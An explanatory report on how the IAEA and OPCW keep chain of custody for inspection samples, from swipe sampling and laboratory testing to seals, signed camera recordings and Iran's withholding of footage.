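# Chain of custody for inspection samples at the IAEA and the OPCW, and its digital counterpart for AI

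## What chain of custody is meant to prove

Chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a sample, where, and how it was protected, from collection to the laboratory's result. Police forces and drug-testing laboratories keep such records, as do two international organisations that inspect states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their inspectors collect dust, soil, blood and debris, and laboratory findings from these samples can support an accusation that a government has broken a treaty. Accused governments often dispute the sample, and inspectors keep the record so that they can respond.

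### Who inspects, and who decides

The IAEA inspects states mainly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty prohibits states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to accept IAEA safeguards, the checks the agency uses to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear energy to weapons (VCDNP, 2022). By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

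Inspectors report a state's non-compliance, but others make the final decision about it. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The statute sets no deadline for doing so. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) describes a recent case. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

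The OPCW dates from 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. An OPCW overview lists three occasions when its inspectors may take samples in a member state: inspections of places such as chemical plants and weapons-destruction sites; challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another; and investigations of alleged use. A state can also invite the inspectors for what the OPCW calls a technical assistance visit.

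Governments also make the decisions at the OPCW, through the Conference of the States Parties, where all members sit, and a smaller Executive Council that meets between the Conference's sessions. The Conference suspended Syria's rights in April 2021. In November 2023, it adopted a further decision on Syria's continued possession and use of chemical weapons, with collective measures to restrict chemical transfers to the country (OPCW, 2023). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

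### Six doubts about a sample

The glossary in the OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), a report by its scientific advisers, defines chain of custody in much the same way, as a chronological record of how people obtained, transferred, handled and disposed of a piece of evidence. The definition covers electronic as well as physical evidence. For certified drug-testing laboratories in the United States, the National Laboratory Certification Program's *Drug Testing Matters* (2024) describes a complete record as one that names every person or storage place that has held the specimen, with the date and purpose of each transfer, until disposal. Even an unexplained gap of a few hours in such a record gives an opponent a basis for challenging the evidence.

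A state that wants to reject a result has six separate objections available:

1. The sample came from somewhere else.
2. Someone contaminated it in handling.
3. Someone swapped it or tampered with it.
4. The laboratory made a mistake.
5. Someone planted the substance before the inspectors came.
6. The result is right, but it has an innocent explanation.

Suppose a tenant sends tap water away for a lead test, gets a bad result, and the landlord disputes it. The landlord could claim that the tenant filled the bottle next door, that the bottle was dirty, that someone swapped it in the post, that the laboratory misread its instrument, or that the tenant put lead in the pipe the night before. The landlord could also accept that the lead is real but say that it comes from the city's main and is not the landlord's responsibility.

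The tenant can prepare for some of this by sending more than one bottle. If the tenant fills a large jug, stirs it and pours the water into two bottles, one for each side's laboratory, the result is a *split sample*, which is one sample divided so that different laboratories or parties can test the same material. If the tenant instead fills two bottles side by side under the running tap, they are *duplicate samples*, taken at the same place and time. Split samples from a well-stirred jug should match, so a mismatch points to one of the laboratories or to something that happened after the pouring. Duplicates can also differ because the water going into each bottle was different. Splitting doesn't help if the jug was dirty, because both laboratories will find the same lead and get the same wrong result.

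A *blank* is a clean sample that goes through the whole process to reveal any contamination along the way. In this example, it is a bottle of pure water that the tenant carries into the kitchen, opens, closes and posts with the others. Any lead in it came from the bottle, the kitchen air, the journey or the laboratory. A *control sample* has known content and tests whether the laboratory can find it. For example, a chemist adds a measured amount of lead to a bottle of water and checks whether the laboratory reports it. Either kind becomes a *blind quality-control sample* if it is labelled like the real samples, so that the laboratory cannot recognise it and take special care over it.

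### Records, seals and extra samples

The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), which predates the OPCW, gives one of the plainer accounts of how inspectors combine these tools. In 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical and biological weapons use. Six experts, from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States, wrote the guidelines for doing so. They made every procedure a recommendation, which the Secretary-General and the states concerned could choose whether to accept.

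The experts relied on records made on the spot to answer the objection that a sample came from somewhere else. The team uses its own equipment to fix the site's coordinates. It numbers each sample with its own code and notes the sample's appearance, the date and place of collection, and the weather between the attack and the sampling. The code also keeps the laboratory from knowing where a sample comes from, which makes it harder for the laboratory to favour anyone. The IAEA does the same with the dust it collects on cotton swipes. According to its *Swipe Check*, the labels remove the identity of the country and the place. However, the OPCW's advisers want laboratories to have more of the context when the task is to work out how someone made a chemical agent, because chemists who know the question can choose better methods.

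Blanks are used to answer the objection that a sample was contaminated. The UN experts thought the major requirement in the laboratory was being able to show that no accidental contamination or cross-contamination had occurred, and they recommended blanks and control experiments for that purpose. This puts the burden of proof on the inspectors and their laboratories, and it is not enough that nobody noticed a problem. More recently, the OPCW's advisers proposed that data be admitted to a planned forensic database only if the laboratory ran blanks and quality-control samples before, during and after the real ones. This is to catch carry-over, which is residue from one sample that stays in the instrument and turns up in the next. A clean blank is good evidence that the shared route and equipment did not contaminate the samples, but it could miss an accident that affected a single bottle.

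A seal and a log of handovers address the risks of swapping and tampering. A tamper-indicating seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, not to prevent it. Custody is weakest when a sample changes hands, so *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence*, a European specification for evidence from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents, organises the record around "custody transfer points" between teams, including those that sample, carry and analyse. The UN experts also wanted a UN official or a member of the investigating team to travel with the samples if possible. At the laboratory, staff would confirm in that person's presence that the seals were intact before opening the container and issuing a receipt listing the number, nature and code of each sample.

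The remaining source of doubt is the laboratory itself. According to the OPCW overview, the biggest challenge for its sampling work is impurities and false positives (results that wrongly show a chemical to be present), because they undermine the credibility of the results. The UN experts' remedy was to send samples to three laboratories. Two start work at once, and the third starts only if their results are inconclusive or contradictory, or if other circumstances call for it. Each laboratory gets one set that mixes possibly contaminated samples with clean ones it cannot tell apart, and another set labelled as clean for calibrating its instruments. (The experts called the clean material "control samples", though in a dispute over contamination it serves as a blank.) The OPCW uses at least two laboratories for off-site analysis. To stay on its list, a laboratory has to keep passing graded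 proficiency tests, which cover chain of custody as well as chemistry, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

The accused state can also receive part of the sample. The UN experts entitled the host country to a duplicate of any sample, provided this did not interfere with a thorough and objective investigation, and OPCW inspectors hand over one portion of a divided sample. This is probably the most useful safeguard against a vague charge of laboratory error, because a state that holds its own portion can test it and publish the result, and others can ask why if it does not.

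### Planting and innocent explanations

Chain of custody begins when an inspector collects a sample. The substance's earlier history is part of what chemists call its provenance, which the OPCW defines as the chronology of a substance's ownership, custody or location, including its production and any changes it has undergone. Custody of the sample covers only the last part of that history. If every seal held, every blank came back clean and every laboratory agreed, the inspectors have shown that a particular substance was at a particular place on a particular day, but not who put it there or why.

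Neither extra samples nor a perfect custody record can settle a state's claim that a saboteur planted the substance inspectors found, as Iran has alleged about uranium particles at one of its sites. Investigators have to look for other evidence, such as how widely the substance has spread, what witnesses saw and what cameras recorded. The OPCW's advisers explain that impurities may also help to show how someone made and stored a chemical agent, and whether samples from different places are related. Anyone planting the substance would have to make all of this evidence consistent, which is harder than leaving a trace in one room. The evidence can help investigators judge how likely planting is, but it cannot rule it out.

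The scene is also least protected before collection. After a chemical attack, the affected country's own emergency services arrive first, and the same advisers warn that these responders may disturb the scene irreversibly, decontaminate incorrectly, or take samples without a plan. Such mistakes can happen without bad intent, but they give a state that alleges planting or contamination real problems to cite.

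A state that offers an innocent explanation raises a different kind of objection, because it accepts the measurement. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but has also been used as a weapon. Under the convention, the difference is the purpose, which no instrument measures. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing on the treaty, explains that any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on the convention's lists. Similarly, uranium traces at an undeclared site call for an explanation, and the Board's finding against Iran concerned the lack of a satisfactory one.

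Good custody still matters indirectly to both objections, because once a state can no longer plausibly claim that the inspectors mixed up the samples, it has to commit to an account of who planted the material or what innocent source it came from. Investigators can sometimes check that account.

### Samples that someone else collected first

Inspectors often reach a site after doctors, soldiers or local officials have already gathered the freshest material, so they regularly have to decide how much weight to give samples they did not collect. The UN Secretary-General's procedures contain the most general rule on this. The procedures are still in use. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports on the current roster of experts and laboratories and on a November 2025 course in sampling and transport.

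The United Nations guidelines of 1989 place the greatest value on samples that team members collect themselves and keep in their physical custody at all times. The team may also accept samples from some other sources, for instance post-mortem samples from attending medical staff, but only in special circumstances. The evidence is weakest when no team can get to the site or to a neighbouring country. The Secretary-General may then evaluate samples that a state has sent in with its accusation, on the understanding that the evaluation rests on information that nobody could verify. The state's samples may be genuine, and the laboratories may analyse them well, but the UN cannot vouch for where they came from.

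Under UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, a later revision, investigators should identify what samples local, national and international bodies collected before the team arrived, then consider whether to accept the existing analysis, retest the same samples or take new ones. Whichever they choose, they should try to include the earlier samples or results in the investigation's records. The passage was written for biological attacks, where days or weeks may pass before anyone asks for an investigation, but the choice is the same for chemical attacks.

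Accepting the earlier analysis means relying on the first collectors for everything, from the place of sampling to the laboratory work. Retesting their sample can correct laboratory errors, but it doesn't establish where the sample came from. A blood tube from a hospital refrigerator, for example, can have a flawless custody record that starts only at the refrigerator. Only fresh sampling starts the record at the scene, and it works only while there is still something to find. The 1989 experts therefore advised that, before the team arrived, the Secretary-General ask the host state, which may well be a party to the dispute, to secure the site, leave physical traces in place where appropriate, and preserve blood, urine and other samples from casualties.

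## The IAEA's swipe samples, from the site to the result

The IAEA's inspectors normally collect their own samples, so the agency's custody record can start at the surface they wiped. Their main tool is the *swipe sample*, a cotton cloth used to pick up dust that may contain particles of nuclear material. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, a 2001 review by agency staff Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, starts from the premise that every nuclear process, no matter how leak-tight, releases a little of the material it handles. The amounts are far too small to endanger health, but the material settles on equipment and walls and stays there. Stephan Vogt, as head of the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust remains no matter how much anyone cleans.

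The method originated in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors at a bombed nuclear facility could not carry out their usual checks and instead wiped pieces of the wreckage with cotton cloths. According to the IAEA, the cloths picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. These terms refer to the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That share is about 0.7% in natural uranium, lower in depleted uranium, and 3% to 5% in the fuel most power reactors use. Weapons typically need around 90%. After field trials in and around 12 nuclear facilities, the Board of Governors approved the method in 1995, and collection began in January 1996.

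Most safeguards measurements check the type and amount of material that a state has declared, but inspectors use swipes to look for undeclared material. An unexpected result therefore raises the possibility of concealment, and the state has good reason to ask whether the dust came from its building.

Inspectors collected about 2,000 swipe samples at more than 100 facilities in the first five years. As of 2021, laboratories analysed over 400 a year on average, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. Inspectors collected 600 in 2023, by the IAEA's count.

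### Packing the kit and wiping the surface

Technicians pack the kits in a clean room at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. The technicians enter through air showers, and the room's air is filtered and pressurised. A standard kit, as Kuhn and colleagues describe it, carries a pre-printed IAEA number and holds seven cotton swipes, each in its own small bag. It also contains larger bags, labels, two pairs of clean-room gloves, a collection sheet with instructions, and a pen, so that the inspector doesn't have to use one that has been in other nuclear plants.

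The agency chose this cotton because it is durable, easy to process and low in uranium. All cloth contains some uranium, and too much would interfere with measuring what the inspector wiped up.

The kit also includes a control swipe. *Life cycle of a sample*, an IAEA infographic by Wagman, lists "pre-inspection check samples" among the contents too, which, as the name implies, are taken before the inspection. An inspector may have visited an enrichment plant in another country the week before, and a cloth wiped over that inspector's gloves or equipment would pick up uranium from that visit. An unused cloth from the same kit tests whether the kit was clean when it left Seibersdorf. Neither cloth can reveal contamination that happens later in the laboratory, so the laboratory needs its own blanks.

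The inspector follows a sampling plan written for the facility. The plan favours places likely to hold traces of past and current work. The inspector opens the sealed package only at the chosen spot, puts on the gloves, wipes the surface several times, and puts each cloth in a separate bag. The inspector then puts all the bags and the paperwork in an outer bag and seals it.

In the early years inspectors took many samples from single points. By 2001 they mostly took composite samples, wiping a larger area with one set of cloths. Kuhn and colleagues report that this reduced the laboratories' work without making the method less sensitive. But if a dispute arises over one particle of highly enriched uranium found on a composite swipe, nobody can say whether it came from the workbench or the ventilation grille, and the location might have helped to explain it.

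Hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control, require a different kit. The first version was large and needed heavy lead shielding for transport. After advice from a hot-cell operator, the agency replaced it with small cellulose wipes in plastic bottles that fit the cell's pneumatic tubes.

### Transport, screening and coding

An inspector delivers the sealed bag by hand, or the agency ships it through what Wagman calls a secure transport process. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency uses performance indicators to monitor every stage of collection, transport and analysis, and one of its laboratories checks items returning from the field, including environmental samples, for radiation.

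At Seibersdorf, staff first screen the swipes with gamma and X-ray spectrometry, which gives them a rough idea of the elements and radioactive isotopes present without damaging the cloth. Screening can also show that a swipe carries a lot of material before it enters a room where others look for single particles.

Staff then label each sample with an anonymous code and divide the swipes between the agency's laboratory and outside ones. Each kit holds several cloths from the same surface, so one laboratory can examine a cloth particle by particle while another measures a second cloth as a whole. The agency can keep the remaining cloths in case a state disputes the result or a measurement fails.

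These cloths are duplicate samples rather than split ones, so a rare particle may be on only one of them. The first laboratory may therefore be right even if a second doesn't find what it reported. A state could reasonably cite the mismatch to challenge the result, and the agency would need more cloths or another visit to resolve it.

The code mainly protects against a biased laboratory. The network includes laboratories in the United States, Russia and China, and without the code, a government accused on the basis of a rival's measurements could easily claim bias. A chemist who wanted to harm a particular state would first have to work out which of several hundred swipes came from there. This is sometimes possible, because a laboratory may recognise an unusual mixture of isotopes that it has measured before, or guess the origin of a swipe that arrives soon after a well-publicised inspection.

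Coding does not reassure a state that distrusts the IAEA itself, because the IAEA holds the key that links each code to a place. Someone with access to the key could attribute one country's swipe to another, by accident or on purpose. The outside laboratories could not tell, because they never knew where the swipe came from.

The dust in a sample provides a partial check against mix-ups. A working plant leaves a characteristic mixture of isotopes, which the agency records as a baseline when it first takes samples there. If a new result matches that baseline apart from a few strange particles, the agency has probably not confused the whole sample with one from elsewhere, though the strange particles still need explaining. Sites where the state has declared no nuclear material have no such baseline, so the state has to rely more heavily on the agency's key and paperwork. A positive result also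 does the most damage at these sites.

### Measuring single particles

In particle analysis, a laboratory transfers dust from the cloth to a small flat disc, finds the few particles that contain uranium or plutonium, and measures them one at a time. There are two established methods for uranium.

In secondary ion mass spectrometry, an instrument fires a beam of ions at the disc and knocks atoms off its surface, some of them electrically charged. A magnet bends the paths of lighter ions more sharply than those of heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately. A quick scan of the disc locates the uranium, and the operator then measures selected particles for longer. The review *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys* describes a test by Varga and colleagues on a sample of mixed enrichments, in which the initial automatic scan found around 2,200 uranium particles.

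The other method uses a nuclear reactor. Staff cover the particles with a film and expose them to neutrons, which split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the film that show where the particles containing uranium-235 are. Staff pick these out and heat them on a metal filament until they give off ions, which a mass spectrometer counts.

The IAEA reports that its instruments can detect uranium and plutonium at weights below a trillionth of a gram. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across, about a hundredth of the width of a hair, contains roughly four trillionths of a gram of uranium, or some ten billion atoms. About 70 million of those atoms would be uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with nine billion in weapons-grade uranium, so counting only one atom in a hundred would be enough to tell the two apart.

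The rarer isotopes are harder to measure precisely. The same natural particle contains only about half a million atoms of uranium-234. If the instrument counts 5,000 of them, random variation alone produces an error of about 1.4%, since the expected scatter in a count is its square root. The rare isotopes are worth measuring because they help show the uranium's history. For example, uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms when uranium has been inside a reactor.

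Particle analysis can therefore support a serious accusation with a speck too small to see. It also makes contamination a constant worry, since one gram of uranium could supply more than 200 billion specks of that size. If an inspector's sleeve carried just one into the wrong building, it would give the same reading as a particle the state had produced itself, and no improvement in the mass spectrometer would help distinguish them.

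Laboratories are also trying to determine a particle's age, meaning the time since someone last purified the uranium. Purification removes thorium-230, which then builds up again as uranium-234 decays, so the ratio of the two indicates the age. Age could help to test an innocent explanation, for example by showing that a particle is older than the building where inspectors found it. But the particles contain very little thorium. After 20 years, a one-micrometre particle of weapons-grade uranium would contain 5,000 to 6,000 thorium atoms, and one of natural uranium about 30. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists dating uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support.

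### Measuring the whole swipe

Bulk analysis treats the cloth as a single sample. The laboratory measures the total uranium and plutonium on it and their average isotopic composition. The IAEA describes this as the more sensitive technique and cites the advantage of covering everything on the swipe. Laboratories always perform particle analysis, and a separate laboratory often does bulk analysis in parallel.

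Bulk analysis measures the average share of uranium-235 in a sample, so it can miss differences between particles. Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one is weapons-grade, at 90% uranium-235. The average is 0.81%, barely above the natural 0.72%. An average of 4% could mean ordinary reactor fuel or one weapons-grade particle for every 26 natural ones, and only particle analysis can distinguish such cases.

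Jovanovic and colleagues tested this kind of problem on two uranium dioxide pellets, according to the same review of mass spectrometry. The pellets had similar average compositions but different spatial distributions of isotopes. Three instruments gave similar results, which showed that one pellet combined low-enriched and depleted uranium.

Particle analysis also has a weakness, because it depends on which particles the laboratory finds and selects. A bulk measurement can check that selection. If the measured particles are all natural uranium but the whole swipe averages 2%, the laboratory has missed something. But bulk analysis may well fail to confirm a single enriched particle even when the particle is real, so a state cannot treat a normal average as proof that the laboratory that found it made a mistake.

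### Qualifying and testing the laboratories

The IAEA's own laboratory has capacity for at most 20% of the environmental samples, according to Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024) in *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The rest go to the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of laboratories in member states that the IAEA has qualified to analyse its samples. By August 2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, but not all of them handle swipes. Wagman counts 16 outside laboratories qualified for environmental samples.

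Qualifying a new laboratory typically takes two to five years. The laboratory needs suitable buildings, instruments and experience, and the agency certifies it for particular techniques. In 2001, one laboratory was in the last stage of certification for finding particles by fission tracks. The number of samples roughly doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the network of laboratories barely grew. Balsley and colleagues report that an average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Delays keep samples in storage for longer and a suspected state waiting, though they do not break custody.

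Faster instruments could relieve some of the pressure. Spectroscopy (2025), a trade magazine, describes a technique that measures thousands of particles within minutes and can distinguish natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium. Its relative standard deviation is as low as 2%.

After a laboratory qualifies, the agency continues to check it by mixing blind quality-control samples with the real ones. Each cloth arrives with a code number and no history, so the laboratory can't tell a clean cloth from a real swipe. If it reports enriched uranium on a clean cloth, the same kind of error on a real sample could lead to a false accusation. The agency keeps the quality-control results in the same database as the real measurements, where its analysts can compare them with known standards.

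Laboratories also take part in open tests, where they know they are being tested. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run several under the name NUSIMEP. *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011) describes one on uranium particles. The organisers broke a glass vial of uranium hexafluoride gas inside a humid chamber, where the gas reacted with moisture to form tiny solid particles that settled on graphite discs. Each laboratory received two discs, one with particles of a single composition and one with a mixture of two. It had to work out which was which, then measure ten particles of each composition.

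The organisers scored each answer in two ways. The z-score is the laboratory's result minus the certified value, divided by a spread the organisers consider acceptable. By the usual convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory and one beyond ±3 is not. The zeta-score divides the same difference by the combined uncertainty of the laboratory's result and the certified value, so a laboratory that is only slightly wrong can score badly if it claimed to be extremely precise.

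Of the 24 institutes that registered, 17 reported results, including seven from the IAEA's network. Truyens and colleagues concluded that laboratories could measure the isotope ratios in particles smaller than a micrometre and distinguish the two compositions. The organisers extended the deadline by almost ten weeks for everyone, and by another two weeks for laboratories that had technical problems or trouble getting access to a reactor.

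A later round used a solution containing uranium and plutonium. *NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) reports that the results were satisfactory overall and within the IAEA's quality goals for bulk analysis. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) describes a further particle test, for which 30 laboratories registered. Each received a disc with thousands of certified particles about one micrometre across.

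These tests are good evidence that competent laboratories can measure uranium particles correctly, but weaker evidence about disputed swipes. The particles came on clean discs, so nobody had to recover them from a dusty cloth. Every sample contained uranium, so the tests could not show how often a laboratory reports uranium that isn't there. The 2019 organisers also promised not to link results to named laboratories, so a state cannot look up the score of the laboratory that measured its swipe. The agency still sees a need for improvement, and its priorities for 2026 include better quality control for particle analysis and suitable reference materials.

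### Why two laboratories can make the same mistake

There appears to be no public, documented case of the IAEA contaminating its own swipes. This is mildly reassuring, though a problem that a blank caught early would probably never become public. The risk is real enough that the agency plans for it, and in the same 2026 document it asks for help detecting and removing contamination on equipment that returns from the field.

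A hypothetical example shows why contamination deserves more attention than laboratory error. If a laboratory wrongly reports enriched uranium on 1 clean swipe in 200, it would produce about three false alarms a year at 600 swipes annually. If the agency instead waits for two laboratories to agree, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same swipe in 1 case in 40,000 (1/200 × 1/200), or about once every 67 years.

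Now assume that enriched uranium, perhaps from the inspector's gloves, contaminates every cloth in 1 of every 1,000 kits before the cloths are distributed. Both laboratories will correctly detect it. The table shows the expected number of false alarms in 40,000 swipes from places with no enriched uranium.

| Laboratories that must agree | All kits clean | 1 kit in 1,000 contaminated |
|---|---|---|
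| One | 200 | about 240 |
| Two | 1 | about 41 |
| Three | fewer than 1 | about 40 |

The second laboratory removes nearly all the laboratory errors, but a third would add almost no benefit because contamination causes nearly all the remaining false alarms. The money would be better spent on blanks and clean kits.

Even the figure of 1 in 40,000 is optimistic, because two laboratories that use the same method, or calibrate with the same faulty reference material, can make the same error. Using different methods reduces this risk, but when one laboratory measures particles and the other measures the whole swipe, they are not repeating the same test, and their error rates cannot simply be multiplied.

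### From measurement to evaluation

The laboratories send their results to a secure database, where the agency's analysts reconnect them with the places where the samples were taken. The analysts compare the results with the state's declaration and with the isotopes they would expect at that type of plant. A group of inspectors, analysts and other specialists assigned to the state then considers the results together with all the agency's other information, such as satellite images and trade records. The agency publishes its overall conclusions in an annual report.

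The database also lets analysts compare sampling campaigns over time, which is probably the best remedy for contamination that misleads two laboratories. A second visit brings a new kit and perhaps a different inspector. If 1 kit in 1,000 is contaminated and the visits are independent, both kits would be contaminated in only one case in a million, and the stray particles would also need to have similar isotopes. A repeated finding is therefore much stronger evidence than a single one. A second visit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the state may have cleaned the room in the meantime.

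## Seals and camera recordings left inside inspected sites

A swipe sample shows what was on a surface on the day an inspector wiped it. For the weeks or months between visits, the IAEA relies on equipment it leaves in the plant, mainly seals on containers and machines, and cameras and radiation sensors that run unattended. This equipment is meant to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken basis for saying that nothing has changed since the last check. Suppose an inspector measures 40 drums of uranium, puts them in a store and seals the door. If the seal is intact six months later, the old measurement still holds and nobody has to open a drum. Otherwise, the inspector has to measure all 40 again.

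Inspectors take swipe samples with them when they leave, but seals and cameras stay on the premises of the state being inspected. The agency therefore has to protect both the equipment and its recordings from tampering by that state.

### What each seal records

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023, down from 27,900 in 2021. For decades the most common type has been the metal cap seal, a coin-sized device of copper and brass that dates from the 1960s. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a multi-stranded wire loops around the item, and the inspector closes the loop by snapping a copper cap onto a metal base. Each seal can be used only once.

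Each metal seal has a number and a unique marking inside the cap, which the IAEA records before use. At the next inspection, the inspector removes the seal, fits a new one and takes the old one to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the marking with the record. The number shows which seal it is supposed to be, and the marking shows whether it is the original or a copy. Over forty years after introducing these seals, the IAEA asked for ideas to improve them. It was then distributing and checking more than 15,000 a year.

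A used seal sent to Vienna for examination becomes evidence that needs its own chain of custody, and the inspector leaves the plant before anyone knows whether the seal was sound. If staff find a problem, the new seal may have been protecting contents that had already changed.

Fibre-optic seals use a loop of optical fibres instead of wire. In one type, closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the loop makes a pattern of bright and dark points unique to that closure. The inspector photographs the pattern when attaching the seal and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit, without removing the seal.

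Electronic seals also use a fibre loop, but they send light through it continually and log the time of every opening and closing. The inspector notes the seal's identity and the time of closing, then later reads the log and compares it with the operator's account. Around 2006 the agency used about 2,000 powered seals a year and some 30,000 unpowered ones. According to the IAEA, a new model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, had started to replace the older electronic seal by mid-2025 and was in use at eight facilities in four states.

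A "field verifiable passive seal" is gradually replacing the metal cap. Inspectors can check it against its record on the spot, so fewer seals have to go back to Vienna. The main advantage for custody is probably that an inspector who finds a damaged seal can measure the contents before leaving.

These seals protect only the opening they close. Even a perfect seal on a drum's lid won't reveal a hole in its side, so inspectors also have to check the container. In 2024 they used a laser mapping system to verify casks of spent reactor fuel in Canada. Another system, a "laser curtain", detects intrusions into a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask in it. The agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

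### What outside testers concluded

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran the best-known independent tests of seals. The team examined hundreds of commercial and government seals and concluded that a practised person could defeat every one, usually quickly and without expensive equipment. Johnston also argued that modest design changes and better training for inspectors would make many seals much harder to defeat.

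It is unclear how far Johnston's results apply to the IAEA. A tester at a workbench can spoil a dozen seals before succeeding, and doesn't have to worry about a camera or a later examination in Vienna. On the other hand, the IAEA's potential opponent is a government, which has more money and patience than a cargo thief. The results seem to justify treating an intact seal as good evidence, but not proof, that nobody opened the container.

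Heidi Smartt, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, described the metal cap to Nuclear Engineering International as "a very simple two-part metal cup seal". The magazine reports that it reveals tampering but presents a number of challenges.

The IAEA acknowledges much of this in its plans. Besides replacing its older seals, it asked member states in January 2026 for help with more secure containment technology. It also wants to detect breaches of its unattended equipment quickly and to evaluate the equipment's vulnerabilities more broadly, particularly those that new technology creates. Neither item is among its 17 top priorities. In the meantime, it can combine methods, for example by pointing a camera at a sealed door. Someone who wanted to enter unnoticed would have to defeat both, and a power cut that stopped the camera would not affect a metal seal.

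### How a camera signs its recordings

The IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023, probably the oldest working digital chain of custody in arms control. While moving from analogue video to digital systems, the agency field-tested models from France, Germany and the United States. Nuclear Engineering International listed improved authentication and encryption among the expected benefits.

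Authentication shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, while encryption prevents outsiders from reading it. In a camera that uses public-key cryptography, the process has four steps:

1. The camera takes a picture and computes its *cryptographic hash*, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes.
2. It uses a secret number, the private key, to turn the hash into a digital signature.
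3. It encrypts the picture and stores it with the signature, the time and a sequence number.
4. The agency decrypts the picture, recomputes the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature.

The camera has to sign its pictures itself, inside a housing that reveals tampering. If it sent unsigned pictures over a cable to a computer for signing, anyone with access to the cable could replace them with forgeries, which would then carry valid signatures.

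The private signing key stays in the camera, out of the host's reach, and the agency controls the key for decrypting the pictures. The agency can give the public key to the host or anyone else, because it can be used to check signatures but not to create them. In older systems that used a single shared secret, anyone able to check a signature could also forge one. The "asymmetric" in the new electronic seal's name refers to the use of separate keys for signing and checking.

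Sharing matters because some national and regional authorities use the same equipment as the IAEA, and they supplied cameras and other hardware in 2024–25. A signature proves only that a particular device produced a file, so the agency must also be able to trust the device it installs, whoever paid for it.

Sequence numbers and times reveal missing pictures. How much a gap matters depends on its length and on what someone could have done during it. If moving a cask of spent fuel takes four hours, a ten-minute gap at a storage pond is probably harmless, but a two-day gap is not. After the longer gap, the inspector can check the seals, look at a second camera's pictures or measure the fuel again. In a workshop that makes small machine parts, even a short gap could hide some production, and the parts may no longer be there to count.

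The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital surveillance, unattended monitoring systems and electronic seals. It calculates this from the number of failures per use, so the figure implies fewer than one failure per thousand uses. It does not measure how long each failure lasted, which is what matters for continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors also have to review what the cameras record, because the agency learns nothing from a signed picture that nobody there sees, as happened in Iran. The agency has authorised deep-learning software to analyse surveillance pictures at seven facilities in Canada, where it substantially reduces inspectors' review time.

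### Iran keeps the recordings

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. The IAEA monitored the production of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, including two of their main parts, rotor tubes and bellows. It also monitored heavy water, which some reactors use, and uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

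The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran's parliament later passed a law requiring the government to stop the additional monitoring, and Iran set 23 February 2021 as the date. Two days earlier, the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding", which let the agency continue necessary monitoring for up to three months. The details were in an unpublished annex, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

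Iranian officials said publicly that the cameras would go on recording but that Iran would keep the recordings. According to IranWire, IAEA inspectors normally extracted the cameras' memory themselves, with an Iranian representative present. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the atomic energy organisation, said that Iran would delete the recordings and remove the cameras if the United States had not lifted sanctions within three months, as reported in IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021).

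The arrangement gave Iran leverage and gave the IAEA a chance to recover the missing months of footage later. When it expired in May, the speaker of parliament said the agency would "definitely" have no right to the footage, but the next day the government extended the arrangement by a month, according to The Iran Primer.

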